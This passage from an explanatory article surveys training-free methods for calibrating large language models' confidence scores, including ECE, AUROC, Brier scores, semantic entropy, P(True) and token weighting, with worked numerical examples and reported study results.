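# Training-free confidence calibration for large language models from output probabilities and sampled reasoning

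## When is a language model's confidence calibrated?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It usually answers factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, and the wording does little to help the reader tell. A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. If the score is reliable, a user can accept answers scored at 95% and look up those scored at 50%, and software that acts on the model's output can stop and pass doubtful cases to a person.

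A language model's confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often its answers are right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Some methods calibrate confidence by retraining the model or by training a second model to predict its mistakes. Training-free methods leave the model unchanged and use what it already produces. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) explains that these methods are useful in practice because they apply to proprietary models and to models whose versions change quickly.

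### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step the network computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token that the software picked. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer $y$, of length $L$, to a question $x$:

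$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The product is the probability that the model writes this exact string, not the probability that the string is true. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split probability between them although they give the same answer, and a popular misconception can have a high probability. Much of the research on confidence is about when the first kind of probability can be used to estimate the second.

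There are two common ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the probabilities are closer together, at about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and at temperature 0.5 they are further apart, at about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Confidence studies often use both methods. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) generated one greedy answer and twenty samples at temperature 1 for each question, then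 counted how many samples agreed with the greedy answer.

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It then goes through post-training, which uses methods such as instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The chatbots people use have been post-trained, which tends to make their token probabilities overconfident.

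### What calibration means and how to measure it

Perfect calibration is the condition that, for every confidence level $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) stated the calibration condition in this form for classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and language model researchers have adopted it. The condition applies to a collection of answers, because a confidence of 80% cannot be checked against a single answer, which is either right or wrong.

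Calibration also depends on which questions are in the collection. For example, a model might give every answer on a test a confidence of 0.6, and get 90% of the easy half of the questions right and 30% of the hard half. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but 30 percentage points too low on the easy half and 30 points too high on the hard half. A good calibration result on one mix of questions is therefore weak evidence about another mix.

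No finite test contains enough answers at a confidence of exactly 0.81 to measure how many of them are right. The usual way round this is to group answers with similar scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

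Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. A lower calibration error is better.

Papers compute ECE in different ways, so their values are not strictly comparable. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used ten. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) used a smoothed version that needs no choice of bins. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes its version as an average of squared gaps.

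All of these measures also require judging whether each answer is right, which is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for free text. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 decide whether a response meant the same as the reference answer, because requiring an exact text match would have marked too many correct answers wrong. Any mistakes these models make in grading affect the calibration figures.

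A low ECE can coexist with useless scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the case of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time: its calibration is perfect, and nobody can tell from the scores which answers to distrust. What is missing is discrimination, the degree to which right answers score higher than wrong ones. The standard measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often you win. With ties counted as half a win,

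$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

where $s^{+}$ is the score of the right answer and $s^{-}$ the score of the wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since only the order of the scores counts, AUROC stays the same if someone halves them all.

The Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper on verifying weather forecasts, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

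$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is also better on this metric. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

### Ten answers, six of them right

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table compares three sets of confidence scores for these answers, with ECE computed over ten equal bins. The last column gives the error rate among the six answers left after a user discards the four with the lowest confidence.

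| Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate after discarding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 | 40% on average |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.374 | 0.361 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.426 | 0.215 | 1 | 0% |

If all ten answers have a confidence of 0.6, they fall into one bin whose accuracy is also 0.6, so ECE is 0. Every right answer ties in confidence with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5.

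If the model assigns 0.99 confidence to each of the six right answers and 0.95 to each of the four wrong ones, the right answer has higher confidence in all 24 right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 1. Both values fall in the top bin, which runs from 0.9 to 1. Mean confidence there is (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.974, accuracy is 0.6, and ECE is the difference, 0.374. ECE depends slightly on the choice of bins. With twenty bins, under Guo and colleagues' convention that a bin includes its upper edge, 0.95 falls in the next lower bin and ECE becomes 0.386.

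The constant 0.6 has a better Brier score than the 0.99/0.95 scores, 0.240 against 0.361. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score decomposes into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the accuracy, and for six right answers in ten it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Resolution measures how well the scores separate answers that differ in accuracy, and it is subtracted from the total. The constant score has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty. The 0.99/0.95 scores have the largest possible resolution, 0.24, but their calibration error is 0.361, nearly all of it from the four wrong answers at 0.95. A Brier score alone therefore does not show whether a method is good at calibration or at resolution.

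Which property matters depends on how the user will use the number. Someone weighing a 60% chance of a correct diagnosis against the cost of another test needs calibration, while someone who only wants to discard the worst answers needs discrimination. The second use is called selective prediction, in which the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those cases. For an image classifier with an accuracy of about 93.5%, they used labelled images to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate at or below 1% with high probability. On new images, the system answered 79% of cases with an error rate of 0.9%. They point out that for this purpose the scores only have to rank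 the cases coherently and need not be probabilities.

The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, not AUROC. It rises with the model's accuracy even when the confidence scores carry no information. For the constant 0.6 above, it would average 0.6, while AUROC is 0.5.

### Repairing the scale

Scores that rank well but sit at the wrong level invite a simple repair. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration method, divides the logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax. The arithmetic is that of the sampling temperature, but the purpose differs: sampling temperature changes which text comes out, while temperature scaling adjusts the confidence in an answer that already exists. For a score $c$ that treats the answer as simply right or wrong, it amounts to

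$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. One chooses $T$ by minimising the negative log likelihood on a held-out set of answers known to be right or wrong. This penalty grows steeply when confidence in a wrong answer is high. Changing $T$ keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not affect AUROC. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this adjustment reduced one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

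The third row of the table shows the second row after temperature scaling, with $T$ fitted to the same ten answers at about 4.8. The Brier score improves from 0.361 to 0.215, but ECE gets slightly worse. This is because the fit lowers the confidence of six right answers to reduce the confidence of four that are badly wrong, and ECE does not give large errors the extra weight that a squared or logarithmic penalty does. Ten answers this cleanly separated are a harsh test, but they show that no value of $T$ can move a score across 0.5. The wrong answers therefore keep a confidence above 0.5.

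### Loose uses of the word

Many papers use "calibration" for any work on confidence scores, including work that tests only how well the scores rank answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 "calibration methods" and measures their "calibration performance" by AUROC. Ni and colleagues define their goal as calibration, giving the example that an answer with 80% confidence should have an 80% chance of being right, but they use AUROC for their main results and report ECE in an appendix.

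AUROC can be a reasonable choice of metric. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and because a score based on agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. But a gain in AUROC is evidence of better ranking, and doesn't establish whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

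The term "uncertainty" also causes confusion. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "confidence" for the estimated probability that one specific answer is correct, and "uncertainty" for how widely the model's probability spreads over all possible answers to a question. An uncertainty score may not lie between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, researchers cannot apply ECE to it directly, and they usually test it by AUROC.

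### Training-free, label-free and black-box

The terms "training-free", "label-free" and "black-box" describe different restrictions on a method, though writers often confuse them. A training-free method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains no separate predictor of correctness. A label-free method uses no answers marked right or wrong. A black-box method uses only the text, without access to token probabilities or anything else inside the model.

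A method can satisfy one restriction and break another. Ordinary temperature scaling is training-free in this sense, since it only rescales an existing score, but it needs labels. The first stage of Ni and colleagues' method needs no labels, but it trains small added components to predict how far sampled answers agree. SupportCal is training-free and fits a temperature without labels, by pulling the post-trained model's probabilities towards those of the pretrained model it came from. However, it needs token probabilities and relies on other models besides the one under test. Counting how many sampled answers agree meets all three restrictions. The black-box restriction is often unavoidable. Tian and colleagues, for example, estimated answer probabilities from ten samples per question because many closed models did not offer token probabilities.

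A method can produce confidence scores without labels, but every method needs them for evaluation, because computing ECE, a Brier score or AUROC requires knowing which answers were right.

Training-free methods start from three kinds of signal. Sampled answers show how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Stated confidence is a number or phrase, such as "80%" or "very likely", that the model gives for its own answer when prompted. The model produces token probabilities as it generates an answer, so they require no extra computation where the provider makes them available.

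## How do token probabilities become a confidence score?

Each token probability describes only the next piece of text, so a confidence score for a whole answer needs a rule for combining the token probabilities. This is difficult mainly because answers differ in length and many strings can express the same answer.

### From tokens to a whole answer

The obvious score is the product of the token probabilities. For a long text the product is too small for a computer to store accurately, so software adds logarithms instead and usually flips the sign:

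$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The result is 0 for a string the model was certain to write, and it grows as the string becomes less likely.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia in two separate prompts, one requesting just the name and the other a full sentence. It answers the first with "Canberra", which is two tokens, "Can" and "berra", with probabilities 0.80 and 0.99. Their product is 0.792, and its negative logarithm is 0.223 + 0.010 = 0.233. It answers the second with "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which is seven tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.80 and 0.99. The product is now 0.434 and the negative logarithm 0.836. The sentence looks much less certain, even though the probabilities for the city's name are the same. Most of the drop comes from the opening "The", which competes with other ways of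 starting the sentence.

Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1, so the probability cannot rise as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 2-token answer has a probability of 0.81, a 20-token answer 0.12, and a 200-token answer less than one in a billion.

Length normalisation divides the negative logarithm by the number of tokens. Converting the result back to a probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

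$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/L} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The table applies it to both answers, first with the probabilities above and then with the probability of "Can" lowered to 0.30, as might happen if the model assigned similar probabilities to Canberra and Sydney.

| Answer | Probability of "Can" | Product | Negative logarithm | Geometric mean |
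|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.80 | 0.792 | 0.233 | 0.890 |
| Full sentence | 0.80 | 0.434 | 0.836 | 0.887 |
| Name only | 0.30 | 0.297 | 1.214 | 0.545 |
| Full sentence | 0.30 | 0.163 | 1.816 | 0.771 |

Normalisation works well in the first two rows, where the two wordings get nearly the same score. In the last two, it hides uncertainty about the city. That uncertainty is the same in both rows, but the sentence has five easy or irrelevant tokens that raise the score from 0.545 to 0.771. SAR, covered in the next section, is meant to fix this by giving more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning.

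Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that length normalisation has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. They interpret it as an assumption that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but it fails when the reference answers are short and a long response is itself a sign that something went wrong.

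### Predictive entropy

A score for one answer ignores what else the model might have written. Predictive entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all possible answers to a question:

$$\text{PE}(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

No one can list every possible string, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. They draw $M$ answers, add up the negative log probabilities of the tokens in each, and average the totals:

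$$\text{PE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(y^{(m)} \mid x)$$

The estimate can be noisy because an answer with a probability of 0.001 rarely appears in a small sample but adds 6.9 to the sum when it does, while an answer with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1. Long answers also raise the estimate, for the reason given above. A length-normalised version divides each answer's total by its number of tokens before averaging.

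Kuhn and colleagues compared the two versions using models with up to 30 billion parameters from OPT, a family of open language models. Normalising made a large difference on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage and the correct answers vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions whose answers are mostly a word or a short phrase.

Predictive entropy is computed once per question, so every answer sampled for that question gets the same value. It can also exceed 1, so it cannot be read as a percentage.

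### Semantic entropy

Predictive entropy treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy with natural logarithms is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94 because the probabilities are the same, even though the model now puts 90% of its probability on Paris.

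Semantic entropy first adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning. If $c$ is a cluster of such answers,

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

"Paris" and "It's Paris" form one cluster with a probability of 0.9, and "London" forms another with 0.1. The entropy falls to 0.095 + 0.230, or 0.33. In the case with Rome, no answers merge, so the entropy stays at 0.94.

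Kuhn and colleagues grouped the answers with a second, much smaller language model, already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go into the same cluster if each follows from the other when read together with the question. The question is included because an answer like "Paris" is not a claim on its own. The researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the clustering model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The method is still training-free, but it depends on a model other than the one under test.

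With ten sampled answers per question, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model gave an average of 3.89 distinct meanings on the TriviaQA questions it got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right. The number of distinct meanings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, while semantic entropy reached 0.83 and 0.77. Semantic entropy also beat predictive entropy, with and without length normalisation, on both datasets at the larger model sizes. A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best on TriviaQA, because higher temperatures produced more varied but less accurate answers.

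The paper's estimator, as written, averages $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters found, giving each cluster equal weight. For the Paris example this yields 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the unlikely London cluster counts as much as the Paris one. The estimator would be unbiased, as Kuhn and colleagues claim, only if each cluster were weighted by the number of samples in it.

Kuhn and colleagues tested discrimination but not calibration. They chose AUROC over the Brier score, arguing that the Brier score needs the total probability of all possible wordings of the correct answer, which nobody can compute for free text.

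### P(True)

Another way round the wording problem is to turn the judgement into a choice between two fixed labels. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, first had a model answer a question. They then gave it a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability of the first option. Later work usually rescales it so that the two options sum to 1:

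$$\text{P(True)} = \frac{p(\text{True} \mid x')}{p(\text{True} \mid x') + p(\text{False} \mid x')}$$

Here $x'$ is the second prompt. Paraphrases no longer compete, length plays no direct part, and the result lies between 0 and 1.

The idea grew out of work by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. These models were also well calibrated when judging whether a human-written option was true or false, except for some overconfidence near the extremes.

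The models had more difficulty judging their own answers. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The researchers suggest this is either because a model's own samples tend to fall near the boundary between what it would accept and reject, or because the model is overconfident about its own text. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved results on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with code and long mathematical solutions. Putting twenty worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC.

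The worked examples weaken the case for P(True) as a label-free score. Each one pairs an answer with the correct verdict, and Kadavath and colleagues drew them from the same test set they were evaluating on. Someone without labelled answers to similar questions has to use the version without examples, which was poorly calibrated.

Nearly all of these results are for pretrained models. In a short test on models trained with RLHF, multiple-choice calibration looked very poor, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three evaluations. P(True) worked less well for Kuhn and colleagues, who found that it did much worse than semantic entropy. However, they used smaller models and ten examples instead of twenty, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other.

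### Contextual calibration

Using P(True) as a confidence score assumes that the model has no prior preference for "True" over "False", or for "(A)" over "(B)". In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed that such preferences can be large. They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on classification tasks such as labelling film reviews positive or negative, with a few labelled examples in the prompt. With one version of the model, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of four examples. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that are common in text generally.

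Contextual calibration measures this bias with an input that has no content. In one prompt, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the empty one:

$$q_k \propto \frac{p_k}{p_k^{\text{empty}}}$$

A real review might score 60% positive and 40% negative. Dividing each score by the model's bias toward that label gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.971 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.047. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 48% and 52%. The predicted label therefore changes to negative, which cannot happen with temperature scaling. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the bias over three inputs with no content: "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder.

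Zhao and colleagues built the method to raise accuracy, and it often did. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% on a news-topic task and from 22.0% to 59.7% on a 14-way topic task. In a few settings accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. They use "calibrate" as in zeroing a weighing scale, and say their goal is different from matching confidence to accuracy. Removing a bias towards one label might also improve that match, but higher accuracy isn't evidence that it does. The method needs a short, fixed list of labels. For free text, they adjusted only the first token of the answer.

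### The reasoning chain or the answer?

Models often write a reasoning chain before they answer, so anyone computing a confidence score must choose which tokens to count. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* on mathematical questions, where a program can check the final number.

The experiments used five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, and Qwen3-4B. The models were tested on three sets of word problems: 1,319 school-level problems from GSM8K; 300 simpler problems from SVAMP; and 400 from GSMHard, which are GSM8K problems made harder with larger numbers.

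Four of their scores reuse the token probabilities from the original response. Each is the arithmetic or geometric mean over either the whole response (the reasoning chain and the answer) or the answer tokens alone. A single unlikely token lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. For probabilities of 0.30 and 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.545 and the arithmetic mean is 0.645.

The other two scores need more computation. One is P(True), and the other uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Ma and colleagues kept the response fixed and ran the network several times with different parts switched off. The more the probabilities for the answer tokens changed between runs, the lower the confidence score.

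The table gives each score's ECE before any fitted correction. It leaves out the geometric mean over the answer, which never differs from the arithmetic mean by more than 0.007.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Chain, arithmetic mean | Chain, geometric mean | Answer, arithmetic mean | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
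| | GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| | SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| | GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| | SVAMP | 82.0% | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
| | GSMHard | 32.0% | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
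| | SVAMP | 72.8% | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| | GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| | SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| | GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.188 |
| | SVAMP | 94.3% | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.061 |

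The arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than either answer-only score in all 15 settings. Ma and colleagues claim the same for the geometric mean, but on SVAMP its ECE was slightly higher for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Some differences are small enough that the confidence intervals overlap.

Answer tokens alone make a poor confidence score because their probabilities are almost always close to 1. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the answer-only score equals the error rate on every test set (for example, 0.042 at 95.8% accuracy), as it would if confidence were always 100%. Once a chain has worked out that 8 − 7 = 1, the model does little more than copy the "1" into its answer, so the token gets a high probability even if subtracting was the wrong step.

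Ma and colleagues argue that the reasoning chain contains many small clues that add up. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, the running average of token probabilities started out the same for right and wrong responses, then drifted up for the right ones and down for the wrong ones. This is evidence that the score discriminates somewhat between right and wrong responses, but it does not explain most of the low ECE figures. When scores are too high in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. If that holds for the DeepSeek model, its mean confidence over the whole response was about 0.90 on GSM8K (65% accuracy), 0.91 on GSMHard (32%) and 0.89 on SVAMP (73%). Mean confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the test, so the score looks well calibrated only where accuracy happens to be near 90%.

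Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. However, it needs access to the network's internals and takes about five extra runs. It also uses labels, because Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate for each model and test set using 100 questions with known answers. Among the scores that used no labels, the lowest ECE on GSMHard was 0.128.

P(True) was the best score in only one setting, but Ma and colleagues found a way to compute it that processes 88% fewer extra tokens on average. They added the true-or-false question to the end of the original response instead of starting again with a new prompt. This version's ECE was as good or better in 10 of the 15 settings.

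In separate tests, Ma and colleagues recalibrated the scores using 7,473 labelled answers for GSM8K, 919 for GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP. One method was isotonic regression, which fits a curve from score to accuracy that can take any shape but never falls. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B show its effect on ECE.

| Test set | Chain, arithmetic mean: raw | Recalibrated | Answer, arithmetic mean: raw | Recalibrated | P(True): raw | Recalibrated |
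|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| GSMHard | 0.457 | 0.055 | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.333 | 0.057 |
| SVAMP | 0.057 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.045 |

Recalibration removes most of the advantage of including the reasoning chain in the average. After recalibration, the arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the mean over the answer alone in eight of the 15 settings, a higher ECE in six, and the same ECE in one. The difference in ECE before recalibration therefore came largely from the overall level of the scores. ECE does not measure how well either score ranks answers.

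Fitting a correction curve to as few as 50 labelled answers improved calibration substantially, but the curves did not transfer reliably between datasets or models. For Llama-3.1-8B's answer-only score, a curve fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, while one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Applying Qwen3-4B's GSM8K curve to Llama-3.1-8B raised ECE by 0.458.

### Which interfaces return token probabilities?

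Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token probability, as Ma and colleagues did. For closed models, access depends on the provider and has narrowed. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues could still get output probabilities for GPT-3, then one of the strongest models available, through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings that request log probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Token probabilities are therefore unavailable for the two most capable models in the guide, and available for the others only when they answer without reasoning.

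Anthropic's interface for OpenAI-compatible software lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores the log-probability setting in requests and always leaves the matching response field empty. It also omits the model's reasoning, so a user could not score the reasoning chain even if log probabilities were available.

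Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini models, then withdrew them from newer ones. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail, with an error message that the model does not support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended, and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. Reports about Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt found that 2.5 Flash still returned them, while a user in the other thread reported that 2.5 had stopped too.

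Without token probabilities, a user can still estimate P(True) by asking the model the true-or-false question repeatedly and taking the fraction of "true" answers, but this requires many calls instead of one.

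## Does it help to weight tokens and answers by meaning?

Length normalisation counts every token equally, so uncertainty about "the" can affect the score as much as uncertainty about a name. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tries to correct this with a method called SAR, which has two parts. TokenSAR gives more weight to the tokens that carry an answer's meaning, and SentSAR lowers the uncertainty of sampled answers that resemble the other samples. Both need token probabilities, and lower values mean higher confidence. In most tests so far, weighting tokens has made little difference or worsened the ranking, while comparing whole answers has often improved it.

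### Weighting tokens

Duan and colleagues first measured where the uncertainty in an answer comes from. They had OPT-13B write ten answers to each question in CoQA and scored each token's relevance by how much the meaning changed without it. Most tokens barely affected the meaning, yet together they accounted for most of the total negative log probability. This is partly because the researchers added up the uncertainty of all tokens with similar relevance, and tokens of low relevance are far more common.

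The relevance of a token $y_t$ in an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$R(y_t) = 1 - \bigl|\,g(x \cup y,\; x \cup y \setminus \{y_t\})\,\bigr|$$

where $g$ is the similarity of two texts on a scale from 0 to 1, which a separate, smaller model estimates. It compares the question and full answer with the same text minus one token. TokenSAR rescales the relevance values to sum to 1 and uses them as weights:

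$$\tilde R(y_t) = \frac{R(y_t)}{\sum_{n=1}^{L} R(y_n)}, \qquad \text{TokenSAR}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \tilde R(y_t)\,\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If every token is equally relevant, this is the ordinary length-normalised score.

In one of the paper's examples, a model answers the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" with "density of an object". The figures below are illustrative.

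| Token | Negative log probability | Share of total | Relevance weight | Weighted value | Share of TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.2 | 8% | 0.70 | 0.14 | 47% |
| of | 1.6 | 64% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 27% |
| an | 0.4 | 16% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 7% |
| object | 0.3 | 12% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 20% |
| Whole answer | 2.5 | | 1.00 | 0.30 | |

The token "of" contributes 64% of the unweighted uncertainty, because the model could have stopped after "density". Weighting cuts its share to 27%. The length-normalised score would be 2.5 / 4 = 0.625, about twice the TokenSAR score of 0.30.

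The weights can also raise the measured uncertainty. In the earlier example, a model was unsure whether the capital of Australia was Canberra, and length normalisation gave the full sentence a score of 0.771, compared with 0.545 for the name alone. If the two tokens of "Canberra" each have a weight of 0.45 and the other five tokens each have a weight of 0.02, the sentence's score falls to 0.572, close to the score for the name alone.

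Removing one token at a time can underrate a repeated key word. If an answer gives the word twice, deleting either copy leaves the meaning intact, so both copies get a low weight.

### Weighting answers

SentSAR starts from $K$ sampled answers. It adds to each answer's probability the probabilities of the other samples, in proportion to their similarity:

$$E(y^{(j)}) = -\log\Bigl(p(y^{(j)} \mid x) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k \neq j} g(y^{(j)}, y^{(k)})\, p(y^{(k)} \mid x)\Bigr), \qquad \text{SentSAR}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} E(y^{(j)})$$

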